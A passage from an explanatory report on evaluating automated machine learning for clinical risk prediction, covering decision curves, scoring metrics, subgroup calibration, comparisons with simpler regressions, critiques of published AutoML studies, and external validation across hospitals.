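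Without resampling, this type of repair is unnecessary, and nothing in these studies suggests that the hypothetical hospital would be worse off.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Good calibration and a good AUROC don't establish that a model improves decisions. Whether it does depends on how bad it is to miss a patient who needs treatment compared with treating one unnecessarily. The risk threshold at which doctors act expresses this trade-off. Doctors who act at a 10% risk accept up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one, so they treat a false alarm as one ninth as bad as a missed death.

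Net benefit uses this ratio to combine both kinds of result. For a threshold *t* and *N* patients,

net benefit = (true positives / *N*) − (false positives / *N*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

At a threshold of 10%, model A flags 300 patients, of whom 60 die and 240 survive. Its net benefit is 60/2,000 − 240/2,000 × 1/9 = 0.0167. This is equivalent to correctly flagging 33 of the 2,000 patients with no false alarms. Flagging everyone gives 100/2,000 − 1,900/2,000 × 1/9 = −0.056, so it does more harm than good. Flagging nobody gives 0 at any threshold.

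A decision curve plots net benefit over the range of thresholds that doctors consider reasonable. These are some points on the curves for the two models:

| Threshold | Model A | Model B | Flag everyone | Flag nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.024 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.017 | −0.056 | −0.056 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.009 | −0.047 | −0.188 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.004 | −0.111 | −0.357 | 0 |

At a 10% threshold, model B flags all 2,000 patients because its lowest predicted risk is 19%. At that threshold and above, the ward would be better off without the model, despite its AUROC of 0.81. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found the same problem in their ovarian data, where the resampled models had a negative net benefit at thresholds of 30% or higher.

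A model with a high AUROC can also be little better than a simple policy. At a 10% risk threshold, ADNEX flagged 578 women, 414 of whom had cancer, for a net benefit of 0.44. Advanced surgery for every woman would have had a net benefit of 0.43, because almost half of them had cancer.

Doctors and patients have to set the threshold. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from several countries named thresholds for ADNEX between 5% and 40%, which is why the curve covers a range. They advise against picking the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity, because doing so assumes that both matter equally.

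Estimates of net benefit are noisy too. In a test set of 400 admissions with 20 deaths, model A's net benefit of 0.017 has a standard error of about 0.009, so the hospital could barely distinguish it from the zero net benefit of flagging nobody. The measure also assumes that the ward can act on every flag. If the ward can monitor only the 100 patients at highest risk, only the models' ranking of patients matters, and models A and B are equally useful.

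### Which score the search should use

Log loss and the Brier score are strictly proper, which means that, on average, only the true risks achieve the best possible score. The true risks also achieve the best possible AUROC, but so do wrong risks that rank patients in the same order. Log loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. For a patient who died, −ln(*p*) is 1.05 if the predicted risk was 35% and 4.38 if it was 1.25%. Model A's log loss is 0.16 and model B's is 0.51, so a search that minimises log loss would choose model A. Predicting a 5% risk for every patient gives a log loss of 0.20.

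Log loss has another advantage for small hospitals, since Schneider and colleagues found much less overtuning with it than with AUROC. But one patient who died with a predicted risk near zero can dominate log loss, whereas the same patient can add at most 1 to the sum of squared errors used to calculate the Brier score.

By default, AutoGluon maximises accuracy for a yes-or-no outcome, and H2O AutoML ranks its models by AUROC. Accuracy is a poor choice here. Model A never gives a risk above 50%, so at the usual 50% cut-off it has the same 95% accuracy as a model that predicts survival for everyone. Both tools can use log loss instead.

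Another option is to reward AUROC and penalise calibration error. Zhou and colleagues compared three objectives on the same diabetes data, with 11 valid runs by AI agents for each:

| Objective | Average AUROC | Average ECE | Runs with an explicit calibration step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.676 | 0.172 | 1 of 11 |
| Brier score | 0.640 | 0.061 | 6 of 11 |
| AUROC and ECE | 0.683 | 0.016 | 10 of 11 |

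Including calibration in the objective did not reduce AUROC. The averages for the Brier score objective largely reflect two failed runs, one of which used SMOTE without recalibrating. The other nine runs had an AUROC of 0.688 and an ECE of 0.005, as good as any objective in the table. The combined objective requires someone to decide how much increase in ECE to accept for a given gain in AUROC. When there are few deaths, it also partly rewards candidates whose ECE is low because of how their predictions happened to be grouped.

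Log loss is therefore the simplest choice for the invented hospital. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025) offers some support from intensive care. In its final step, a logistic regression combined a model of notes with a model of vital signs. The regression minimised log loss and had a calibration slope of 0.98, and later recalibration changed nothing. However, the study's adaptive ECE was 0.133, which is hard to reconcile with such a slope. The team's method of calculating ECE may explain the mismatch, and ECEs from different papers are not safely comparable.

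After the search, the hospital should report more than the score that the search optimised. Van Calster and colleagues recommend the AUROC, a smoothed calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), kept this list. They advise against the AUPRC because it ignores patients correctly left unflagged and mixes how well a model ranks patients with how useful it is. The AUPRC can still be used to detect leaked columns, as LeakBench showed, but a hospital should not use it to decide whether a model is worth having.

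### Age, sex and ethnic group

A model can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for particular groups. Suppose model A predicts 50 deaths among the hospital's 1,000 women and 50 among its 1,000 men, but 35 women and 65 men die. The total is right, but the ratio of observed to expected deaths is 0.70 for women and 1.30 for men, so the ward would watch too many women and too few men. A separate calibration plot for each group, or at least a separate ratio, reveals the problem. Comparing net benefit by group at the same threshold shows whether the miscalibration changes decisions.

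*Fairness gaps persist in clinical AI metrics* describes a review that found 63 fairness measures in 42 publications. Many of the measures lacked clear clinical validity. In a small hospital, an automated search that had to satisfy several of them would have little data to learn from. If 200 of the 2,000 admissions are patients from an ethnic minority and 10 of those admissions end in death, the observed-to-expected ratio for a well-calibrated model could be anywhere from 0.55 to 1.83, and an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of 0.09. The hospital can rule out only gross errors for such a group, and should publish the number of deaths beside each result.

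It seems unclear whether automated search widens or narrows the differences between groups, as no study compares them before and after a search. Search may harm some groups because it optimises an average. For example, a candidate that improves log loss by 0.01 for 1,800 patients and worsens it by 0.05 for the other 200 still improves the average by 0.004. But a wider search may also find a candidate that is better for everyone.

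The nearest evidence concerns oversampling, one of the steps a search may choose. *The prediction of all-cause mortality in end-stage kidney disease patients* compared an XGBoost model trained with and without it. Sensitivity fell by 2.73% and specificity rose by 6.20% overall, and almost every subgroup changed in the same direction. These results do not establish whether the gaps between groups grew or shrank. The hypothetical hospital can check whether its own search changed the gaps by calculating sensitivity and specificity for each group, both for its first, untuned model and for the model the search selected.

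## Comparing the automated model with a simpler one

The invented hospital's search ends with an automated model, perhaps an ensemble of boosted trees. The alternative is a logistic regression with about ten predictors, which fits on one page and which a doctor can check by hand. The hospital should prefer the automated model only if its predictions are enough better to justify the extra work of checking, explaining and maintaining it.

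### A fair comparison

Both models have to predict the same outcome at the same moment for the same patients, and learn from the same admissions. They should also receive the same variables. If the automated model gets 300 variables and the regression gets ten, the automated model could perform better because of the extra data. For example, Imrie and colleagues' diabetes model lost most of its lead once an ordinary Cox model had the same variables.

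A regression is a weak baseline unless it is built carefully. Suppose that 10% of patients with very low sodium die, compared with 3% of those with normal sodium and 12% of those with very high sodium. A straight line through these risks is almost flat, so sodium would look useless, whereas a decision tree can easily capture the pattern. The analyst can let the regression fit a curve instead, which adds one or two parameters. The penalty that shrinks the regression's weights also needs tuning, with the same cross-validation used to score the automated candidates.

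If the ward already uses a bedside score, the comparison should include it. The hospital should first recalibrate the score on the training data so that the comparison of calibration and net benefit is fair.

The hospital can build the comparison into its nested cross-validation. In each outer round, it fits the regression on the same admissions that the search used, predicts the held-out admissions with both models, and calculates the difference between the two AUROCs. It then averages the five differences and bootstraps the patients to get a confidence interval for the average.

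Scoring both models on the same patients makes the estimated difference between their AUROCs much more precise than either AUROC alone. If both AUROCs have a standard error SE, and their errors have a correlation *r*, the standard error of the difference is SE × √(2 × (1 − *r*)). With 100 deaths, SE is 0.029. If *r* is 0.9, the standard error of the difference is 0.013, and its 95% interval is about ±0.025. Checking whether the two models' separate intervals overlap is a much cruder test, because they overlap until the AUROCs differ by 0.11.

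Even the paired comparison can detect only large gains at this hospital. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.01, it would need data that include about 1,300 deaths. If it finds no significant difference, one model may still be better, but the hospital has no reason to choose the more complicated one.

### What the reviews found

Thirunavukarasu, Elangovan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical performance of automated machine learning*, reviewed 82 medical studies that had used 26 AutoML platforms on images, tables and other data. Their search ended in July 2022, so they cover an older generation of tools. In 35 of the studies, they found figures for AutoML next to figures for another model or for clinicians. AutoML usually came out ahead on AUROC and AUPRC, but not on F1, which depends on the chosen threshold:

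| Measure | Comparisons | AutoML highest | AutoML lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 37 | 28 | 5 |
| F1 score | 26 | 11 | 6 |
| AUPRC | 12 | 10 | 2 |

These counts give a lead of 0.001 the same weight as a lead of 0.1. Only 12 studies had both a comparison and confidence intervals, and in those AutoML had a significantly higher AUROC in 6 of 17 comparisons. Thirunavukarasu and colleagues called a difference significant only if the two intervals didn't overlap. This test is too strict for models scored on the same patients, so the real number may be higher than six.

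The studies' conclusions were more favourable to AutoML than their data. Fifty-seven studies compared AutoML with conventional methods in their text. The researchers called AutoML superior in 28, comparable in 29 and inferior in none, even though it had the lowest AUROC in five comparisons. One reviewer checked these conclusions against the reported figures and found support for 11 of the 28 claims of superiority and 16 of the 29 claims of comparable performance.

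Reporting was also poor. The median study met 14 of the 27 criteria in DECIDE-AI, a checklist for early clinical studies of AI decision support, and no study met the criteria on patient involvement or on safety and errors in the results. The checklist is meant for tools in live use, and many of these studies only analysed old data, so some of the unmet criteria reflect the type of study more than careless reporting.

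The review's abstract swaps two results, which could mislead someone choosing a tool. It names AutoPrognosis as the best platform on unstructured data, such as images, and Amazon Rekognition as the best on structured data, such as tables. The results section correctly gives the reverse, since AutoPrognosis works on tables and Rekognition on images. Eryılmaz and Kılıç (2025), in *A literature review on disease detection with automated machine learning*, repeat the finding with the right data types, but they mistake the 75.6% of comparisons in which AutoML had the highest AUROC for an AUROC of 75.6%. AutoPrognosis's ranking is weak evidence in any case, because the platform was compared only with TPOT, on the single problem of predicting death from cystic fibrosis.

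A much larger test used insurance claims instead of hospital records. In *Benchmarking AutoML frameworks for disease prediction using medical claims*, Romero, Deypalan and colleagues (2022) gave auto-sklearn, H2O and TPOT up to 48 hours each to predict who would develop one of six diseases in the following year. The tools were trained on 300,000 people, with 3,511 columns of diagnosis codes and demographic data, and were tested on samples from 11.7 million others. The typical AutoML model had a higher AUROC than a random forest, by 3.6% for kidney disease and 13.6% for lung cancer. No tool was consistently the best, and every model had a low AUPRC.

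The gain was largest for lung cancer, the rarest of the six diseases, with about 160 cases among the 300,000 people. A random forest needs many cases, so it was probably a weak baseline there. Romero and colleagues didn't include a logistic regression, so their study can't establish whether AutoML outperforms a simple model.

The 2026 review of diabetes prediction, *Methodological Approaches to and Reported Performance of Applications of Automated Machine Learning*, concluded that AutoML did not consistently outperform other models when validation was rigorous. Very high AUROCs were more common in studies with a higher risk of bias. But only 2 of the 13 studies used a fully automated pipeline, and 10 relied mostly on manual work, so the review contains little evidence about automation itself. It also cites a meta-analysis of many kinds of prognostic model, which found that machine learning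 outperformed logistic regression mainly in studies at high risk of bias and had no advantage in those at low risk.

### Why the gains are often small

A better algorithm cannot help if the information it would need isn't in the record. In *The Ceiling Is in the Channel*, Chowdhury, Jahan and colleagues (2026) try to measure how often this is the problem. They define the ceiling as the best performance any model could reach with a given set of variables, and the learner gap as how far a particular trained model falls below it. They measure both in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of deaths a model flags and the share of survivors it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5.

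The invented hospital's four risk groups from the previous section show how a ceiling arises:

| Group | Share of all deaths | Share of all survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 admissions, 35 deaths | 35% | 3.4% |
| 200 admissions, 25 deaths | 25% | 9.2% |
| 500 admissions, 25 deaths | 25% | 25% |
| 1,200 admissions, 15 deaths | 15% | 62.4% |

The best rule flags every group that contains a larger share of the deaths than of the survivors, here the top two. It flags 60% of the patients who died and leaves 87.4% of the survivors unflagged, so its balanced accuracy is 0.737. No algorithm can do better if the record contains only the patient's group. In general, the maximum balanced accuracy is ½ × (1 + *D*), where *D* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two columns. Here *D* is 0.474.

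A real table has far too many combinations of values to list this way, so Chowdhury and colleagues estimate the ceiling with a model:

1. Balance the data so that patients with and without the outcome count equally.
2. Train a model on some of the patients and predict the probability *q* for the others, until everyone has a prediction.
3. Calculate ½ × (1 + the average of |2*q* − 1|).

A *q* near 0 or 1 means that the record almost settles the outcome, and a *q* of 0.5 means that it gives no information. The study used this method on three datasets, of which only the readmission data come from hospital stays:

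| Data | Outcome | Logistic regression | Boosting | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99,343 hospital stays of people with diabetes | Readmission | 0.6016 | 0.6223 | 0.6225 |
| 253,680 answers to a telephone survey | Diabetes | 0.7461 | 0.7518 | 0.7522 |
| 10,219 adults in a national health survey | High blood sugar | 0.7426 | 0.7541 | 0.7623 |

Boosting beat logistic regression by only 0.006 to 0.021, and according to these estimates a more elaborate search could add at most 0.008. Adding variables helped more. In the health survey, the estimated maximum was 0.711 with questionnaire answers alone, 0.715 with physical measurements alone and 0.762 with both.

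The near-zero gaps are weaker evidence than they look, though, because the score and the ceiling both came from the same boosting model. If a model's balanced predictions are well calibrated, step 3 returns the model's own balanced accuracy, however crude the model is. Suppose the invented hospital had a model that separated out only the 100 sickest admissions and gave everyone else the same risk. Its balanced accuracy and the estimated ceiling would both be 0.658, although the best achievable with the four groups is 0.737.

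In the study, boosting exceeded the readmission ceiling of 0.6055 estimated from the logistic regression's predictions. Chowdhury and colleagues respond to the charge of circularity by noting that a random forest and a neural network did leave large gaps. But on the readmission data, the random forest ranked patients almost as well as boosting, with an AUROC of 0.665 against 0.669, and still had a balanced accuracy of only 0.535. This suggests that the low balanced accuracy came more from a badly placed risk threshold than from information the forest had missed.

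Agreement between different algorithms is better support. The ceilings estimated from four algorithms differed by at most 0.009 on the telephone survey and 0.020 on the health survey. On the readmission data they ranged from 0.567 to 0.623, so the result is least certain for the data most like a hospital's own.

The method also assumes that the model's probabilities are close to the true ones, which takes a lot of data. The readmission estimate was still rising when the researchers increased the training data from three quarters to the full amount, so they call it a lower bound. A second error makes the estimate too high. When they shuffled the outcomes at random, the estimate was 0.515 instead of the expected 0.500. The published interval of 0.6213 to 0.6240 does not account for either error.

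A ceiling applies only to the variables as coded, the patients in the data and balanced accuracy. Another hospital may have a different ceiling, and a model that reaches it can still give badly calibrated risks. The invented hospital cannot usefully estimate its own ceiling, since shuffled outcomes gave an estimate of 0.531 even with 10,219 people. Before running a longer search, it can still try adding a variable that nobody has recorded so far, such as whether the patient could walk unaided before admission.

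### Papers in which AutoML beats the same rivals

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 report much larger gains, each for a single disease or operation. Their AutoML systems use a search that moves a population of candidates towards the best ones found so far, with the search named after, for example, leeches or hikers. Each paper compares its system with logistic regression, a support vector machine and three forms of boosting (AdaBoost, XGBoost and LightGBM), and AutoML performs best in every paper.

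In *Construction of an automated machine learning-based predictive model for postoperative pulmonary complications*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2025) predicted lung complications after lung cancer surgery and left out AdaBoost. Wang, Bian and colleagues (2025) studied teenagers with broken shinbones in *Explainable machine learning-based prediction of early and mid-term postoperative complications*. Xue, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied stomach cancer surgery in *Development and clinical application of a postoperative complication prognosis prediction model*. In *Construction of a predictive model for the efficacy of enhanced external counterpulsation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) predicted which patients with heart failure would benefit from a treatment that squeezes the legs in time with the heartbeat. In *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia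 patients*, Zhan, Yang and Wang (2026) predicted thirst after an anaesthetic.

| Study | Patients (events) | Test set (events) | Split | AutoML AUROC, training | AutoML AUROC, test | Logistic regression, test | Best rival, test | Other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | 286 (89) | 57 (18) | Random | 0.904 | 0.878 | 0.588 | 0.771 | None |
| Wang and colleagues | 624 (158) | 125 (32) | Random | 0.967 | 0.925 | 0.735 | 0.863 | None |
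| Xue and colleagues | 1,023 (165) | 208 (39) | By hospital | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.753 | 0.848 | The test set is a second hospital |
| Zhang and colleagues | 550 (330) | 165 (104) | Random, two hospitals pooled | 0.932 | 0.925 | 0.751 | 0.852 | None |
| Zhan and colleagues | 928 (510) | 278 (147) | Random | 0.932 | 0.905 | 0.751 | 0.845 | 152 later patients, same hospital: 0.881 |

AutoML scored 0.06 to 0.11 higher than the best comparison model. In two of the studies, the AutoML model used the same algorithm as one of the comparison models. Qiu's search chose LightGBM and reached 0.878, while LightGBM on its own reached 0.771. Zhan's tuned XGBoost reached 0.905, compared with 0.845 for the comparison XGBoost. Tuning and removing useless columns can help a lot in a small table, especially if the comparison models keep all the columns or their default settings. Only Zhan and colleagues describe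 how they tuned the comparison models.

Some of the comparison models were badly set up. In the fracture study, the reported sensitivity and specificity imply that logistic regression flagged 116 of the 125 test patients, although only 32 had a complication. Its low accuracy (31%, against 78% for AutoML) is therefore mostly due to its threshold. None of the five studies compared its model with an existing clinical score. Qiu and colleagues mention one, ARISCAT, which doctors already use to predict lung complications, but they compared their model only with other algorithms.

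The test sets are also small. With 18 events among 57 patients, an AUROC of 0.878 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.77 to 0.99, and the study reports no interval for the difference between models.

Several of the numbers reported by Xue and colleagues are inconsistent. They report that 39 of the 208 test patients had complications and that the AutoML model had a sensitivity of 0.8333, which would mean it correctly identified 32.5 patients. The sensitivities of all six models correspond to whole numbers of patients only if there were 150 complications, and the AutoML model's precision and accuracy fit 150 patients with complications and 169 without. The researchers write that they created synthetic patients only in the training set, so the source of the extra 111 cases is unclear. The abstract also gives a different split (716 and 307 patients) from the methods section (815 and 208).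 This was the only one of the five studies to test on a separate hospital, but its results can't be relied on until someone explains the discrepancy.

In the heart failure study, 104 of the 165 test patients responded to treatment. At that rate, the reported sensitivity of 0.843 and specificity of 0.916 would give an accuracy of 0.870 and a precision of 0.94, but Zhang and colleagues report 0.895 and 0.815. Two of their three example patients had hearts that pumped out 36% and 45% of their blood with each beat, although the study excluded patients below 50%.

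Wang and colleagues and Xue and colleagues both tested how well their search coped with noisy data, and they report the same figures. On clean data, both give an average AUROC of 0.84 across the search methods and 0.91 for their own method. Both also report eight selected predictors with an average correlation of 0.67 (standard deviation 0.08), and an average of 10.8 predictors chosen by the competing methods. It's hard to see how a study of teenagers with fractures and a study of adults with stomach cancer could produce identical figures, and neither paper explains it. These tests are best set aside until someone has checked them against the raw data.

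The thirst study is the best reported of the five. Zhan and colleagues give intervals for every AUROC and test the differences on the same patients, and AutoML's lead over XGBoost is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.013). They also tested the model on patients from the following months. The AUROC held up at 0.881, but the calibration slope was 0.58 and the predicted risks were too high on average. They report no results for the other models on these later patients, so it's unknown whether AutoML would still have outperformed them.

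At least three more papers use a similar design: *Development of a prediction model for postoperative urinary tract infection*, *Prognostic assessment and intelligent prediction system for breast reduction surgery* and *Development of a prognostic prediction model and visualization system*, which concerns nose surgery and includes 117 patients from a second clinic. Counting each as separate support for AutoML would overstate the evidence, because they use the same kind of search and the same comparison models, and probably share many weaknesses. The five studies examined here are weak evidence that an automated search beats a carefully fitted regression, and hospitals shouldn't base their expectations on the large gains these studies report.

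### Appraising such a paper with TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI

Two guides help readers do this checking systematically. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a 27-item checklist of what researchers should report about a prediction model, including the number of patients and events in each dataset, the handling of missing values, the reasons for the sample size, and performance with confidence intervals. PROBAST+AI (2025) is a set of questions for judging whether the methods could have made a model look better than it is, and whether the study's patients resemble those the reader has in mind.

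The two guides serve different purposes, because a study can be completely reported and still be flawed. But good reporting lets readers see the flaws. For example, a reader can multiply the sensitivity in the stomach cancer study by the number of events only because Xue and colleagues published both.

PROBAST+AI has separate questions for building a model and for testing it, and groups both sets into four domains. Applied to the thirst study, they lead to points like these:

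- **Participants and data sources.** The model is supposed to help when patients are too drowsy to report their thirst. But the study included only patients who could give a reliable score within 30 minutes of reaching the recovery room, so it excluded many of those the model is for.
- **Predictors.** All six, including blood loss and the length of the operation, are known when the patient arrives in the recovery room, which is the prediction time. This domain raises little concern.
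- **Outcome.** Trained nurses asked every patient for a score from 0 to 10, and 4 or more counted as thirst. Zhan and colleagues don't report whether the nurses knew which drugs the patient had received, which could have influenced how they asked.
- **Analysis.** The researchers kept the test patients out of the search and filled in missing values separately in each training run. The poor calibration on later patients is the main concern, and they say themselves that nobody should use the individual risks before recalibration.

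Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that patients who are awake can say they are thirsty. For these patients, the simpler method the automated model has to outperform is a nurse asking them, and no comparison of algorithms includes that.

In the original PROBAST, a high risk of bias in any one domain makes the overall risk high. Reviewers don't always follow this rule. In the diabetes review, most of the 13 studies had a high risk of bias in the participants domain, but only about a third were rated high risk overall. Readers of such reviews should check the rating for each domain as well as the overall rating.

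## Testing the model at other hospitals

The comparisons so far have mostly tested models on patients from the hospital that supplied the training data. But the invented hospital may want to share its model with a neighbour or use one that another hospital built. External validation means testing a finished model on patients from another hospital, region or period. Models usually do worse in these tests, partly because the patients differ and partly because hospitals work and keep records differently.

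### What differs between hospitals

Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, converted intensive care records from four databases to a common format and applied the same outcome definitions to all of them. The databases still differed a good deal:

| | Dutch | Swiss | American, 208 hospitals (eICU) | American, one hospital (MIMIC-IV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
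| Stays | 20,636 | 32,338 | 182,774 | 75,652 |
| Median hours in intensive care | 24 | 24 | 42 | 48 |
| Surgical admissions | 72% | Not recorded | 19% | 34% |
| Death in intensive care | 15.8% | 8.2% | 5.5% | 7.3% |
| Acute kidney injury | 18.6% | 23.2% | 37.9% | 41.7% |
| Sepsis | 4.2% | 6.6% | 4.7% | 5.6% |

They could not tell whether the different outcome rates came from different patients, different record keeping or both.

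*Case mix*, the make-up of a hospital's patients by age, illness and severity, can lower a model's AUROC even if all its predicted risks are correct. The invented hospital's well-calibrated model A has an AUROC of 0.81. Suppose a smaller hospital transfers its sickest patients and treats the mildest cases at home, so it has only the two middle risk groups (12.5% and 5%), with 1,000 patients each. In these groups, 125 and 50 patients die, as predicted. But the AUROC is 0.62 because the patients who were easy to rank are gone.

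*Comparison of deep learning and conventional methods for disease onset prediction* (John, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested dementia models for people aged 55 to 84, in which age was a major predictor. The models consistently did badly on one test database, which covered only ages 55 to 65.

Calibration can change when the outcome is more or less common at another hospital. If that hospital has fewer deaths because its patients are younger, and age is one of the model's inputs, the predicted risks can stay correct. If it has fewer deaths because of something that isn't an input, such as better nursing, the predicted risks will be too high. For example, if better nursing halved the death rate, about 5% of the patients with a predicted risk of 10% would die, and doctors who treat patients at a predicted risk of 10% or more would treat many unnecessarily.

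*Coding habits* change what the model receives. Suppose the invented hospital codes heart failure at every admission because insurers pay for it, and another codes only the main reason for the stay. The same patient would then get a lower predicted risk at the second hospital. A common data format doesn't solve this. John and colleagues used only databases that shared one, and they still name incomplete records and coding differences as possible reasons for poor results elsewhere.

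*Test ordering* also differs between hospitals. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues give the example of a hospital whose sepsis pathway prescribes a fixed set of tests whenever staff suspect infection. A model can learn to rely on the presence of those tests instead of the biology of sepsis, and will then do worse at a hospital with another pathway. The timing of tests matters as well, because the second version of the Epic sepsis model gives no reliable prediction in the first hour until a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues found that 9.8% of sepsis cases at one health system and 30.1% at another met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count, so the model could not warn about them.

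*Outcome definitions* can depend on the same habits. Wong and colleagues counted an infection as suspected only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. A hospital whose doctors order cultures more readily will therefore record more sepsis than another hospital with identical patients.

A hospital's record software determines which columns its data contains. The Dutch database gives age only in groups, and the Swiss one identifies stays but not patients, so researchers cannot keep all of a patient's stays on the same side of a data split. A model that uses exact age or previous admissions would need a substitute for whichever is missing, and any substitute changes the model somewhat.

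### Why a search may favour local habits

An automated search keeps whatever raises the score at the hospital where it is run. Suppose the invented hospital's search ends with two finalists. Candidate X relies heavily on whether a doctor ordered a lactate test and has a true AUROC of 0.82 on the hospital's future patients. Candidate Y relies on vital signs and has an AUROC of 0.80. The search picks X because it is the better model for that hospital. At a hospital that measures lactate in everyone, X falls to 0.74 and Y to 0.79.

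Unlike overtuning, which comes from having too few validation patients, this problem does not shrink as their number grows. With a million admissions from the same hospital, the search would choose X even more reliably. Nested cross-validation at one hospital cannot reveal the problem, because the held-out patients were treated on the same wards as the training patients.

No published study seems to isolate how much performance a model loses at other hospitals because it was picked as the best of many candidates at one. Researchers would have to save every candidate from a search, score them all at several other hospitals, and check whether the one that scored best at the original hospital loses more performance than the rest. They could also test whether longer searches increase the loss.

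John and colleagues provide some indirect evidence by testing whether more flexible models transfer worse. They built models to predict lung cancer, dementia and bipolar disorder on six databases and tested them on eleven, from North America, Europe and Asia. The inputs were age, sex, a score for other illnesses, and yes-or-no columns for diagnoses and drugs. They compared logistic regression and XGBoost with two neural networks, a ResNet and a Transformer.

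The four methods did not differ significantly in AUROC on held-out patients from the same database, but logistic regression and XGBoost did significantly better than the neural networks on other databases. The difference came from models built on the four smaller databases. Models built on the two largest, with up to 7.8 million people, did about equally well regardless of method.

This fits the idea that flexible models learn patterns that don't carry over to other hospitals, but those patterns may have come from chance as much as from local practice. One Transformer, trained on a Korean database with only 41 lung cancer cases, had an AUROC of 0.85 there and did poorly elsewhere. There were also many more external than internal comparisons, which made a difference easier to detect externally. XGBoost, whose settings John and colleagues chose by grid search, transferred as well as logistic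 regression, so there is no evidence here that tuning in itself makes models transfer worse.

### Freezing the model before the test

An external test is fair only if nobody changes the model after seeing the new hospital's results. *Interpretable machine learning models using early dynamic clinical features*, a study of septic shock, describes a strict test. The team fitted all preprocessing steps on MIMIC-IV and applied them unchanged to the eICU database. They did not retrain or recalibrate the model, choose new variables, tune settings or move the classification threshold.

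For an AutoML model, the whole pipeline has to stay frozen. If the invented hospital's pipeline fills in a missing sodium with 139, the median of its own training patients, it has to use 139 at the next hospital too, even if the median there is 137. Recalibrating the model for the new hospital is often sensible, but the team should report the frozen result first. Otherwise readers can't tell how well the original model performs at the new hospital and how much recalibration improved it.

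*Applications of artificial intelligence in non–small cell lung cancer* includes a checklist for external tests. It lists tuning on the external data and refitting the scaling on the combined data as common mistakes, and recommends at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it. A hospital like the invented one, with 100 deaths, would just meet that minimum. Even then, a well-calibrated model's ratio of observed to expected deaths could fall between about 0.83 and 1.21 by chance. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole procedure, from assembling a good dataset to judging whether the model is clinically useful.

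### Choosing the test hospitals

The simplest design tests the model, unchanged, at one hospital that contributed no data to its development. This shows how the model performs at only one other site, and the test may be easy to pass if that hospital belongs to the same group as the original one and uses the same software and protocols.

Testing a model on data from a later period at the original hospital checks how it handles changes over time, but not how it handles another hospital's coding or test ordering, so some researchers don't count it as external validation.

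If several hospitals can pool their data, they can leave out one at a time. Researchers also call this internal-external cross-validation. Clift, Dodwell and colleagues (2023), in *Development and internal-external validation of statistical and machine learning models*, used a design of this kind to compare regression with machine learning for predicting death from breast cancer within ten years. With an automated search and five hospitals, it would work like this:

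1. Set hospital 1 aside.
2. Run the complete search on the other four. To score a candidate, train it on three of them and validate it on the fourth, then rotate.
3. Train the winner on all four and score it on hospital 1.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for each of the other hospitals, and report the five scores separately.
5. Run the search once more on all five hospitals to get the final model.

The validation in step 2 is the best available protection against choosing a model that relies on one hospital's habits. A candidate that depends on how one hospital orders lactate tests would score badly whenever the validation hospital orders them differently. With 100 candidates, the five rounds take 2,005 training runs and the final search takes another 501, which together is about as many as nested cross-validation at a single hospital.

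The protection covers only habits that differ among the five hospitals. If all five order lactate in the same way, the search can still rely on that habit. Nobody has tested the final model at a sixth hospital, so the five scores only suggest how it would perform there.

A stable AUROC can also be misleading, because patients at some hospitals are easier to rank by risk. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues trained a sepsis model on eICU, where its AUROC was 0.749. Its AUROC rose to 0.769 on MIMIC-IV, but a model trained on MIMIC-IV itself reached 0.824, which is 0.055 higher. They recommend training a local model for comparison whenever the new hospital has enough patients. A hospital with 100 deaths has too few to train a network like theirs, but it could fit a small penalised regression.

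### Why a pooled score hides bad hospitals

Some teams combine the patients of all test hospitals and report a single AUROC, which can make a useless model look reasonable. Suppose hospital 1 has 1,000 admissions with 200 deaths, and hospital 2 has 1,000 admissions with 20 deaths. A model gives everyone at hospital 1 a risk of 20% and everyone at hospital 2 a risk of 2%. Its AUROC within each hospital is 0.50 because all patients there get the same risk. The pooled AUROC is 0.73, because most patients who died were at hospital 1 and more than half of the survivors were at hospital 2.

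A pooled score also gives large hospitals more weight than small ones and lets errors in opposite directions cancel out. In LeakBench, the AUROC was 0.925 pooled across 12 hospitals but 0.866 at the worst one.

The four health systems that tested the second Epic sepsis model reported their results separately:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
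| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Correct alerts at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases, and a pooled result would not have shown this. Oregon had a lower AUROC than MetroHealth, but a larger share of its alerts were correct because sepsis was about three times as common there. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins outside the hospital than sepsis that develops in hospital, which is often more complicated. The two systems with the lower AUROCs were the ones that consisted of a single specialist centre.

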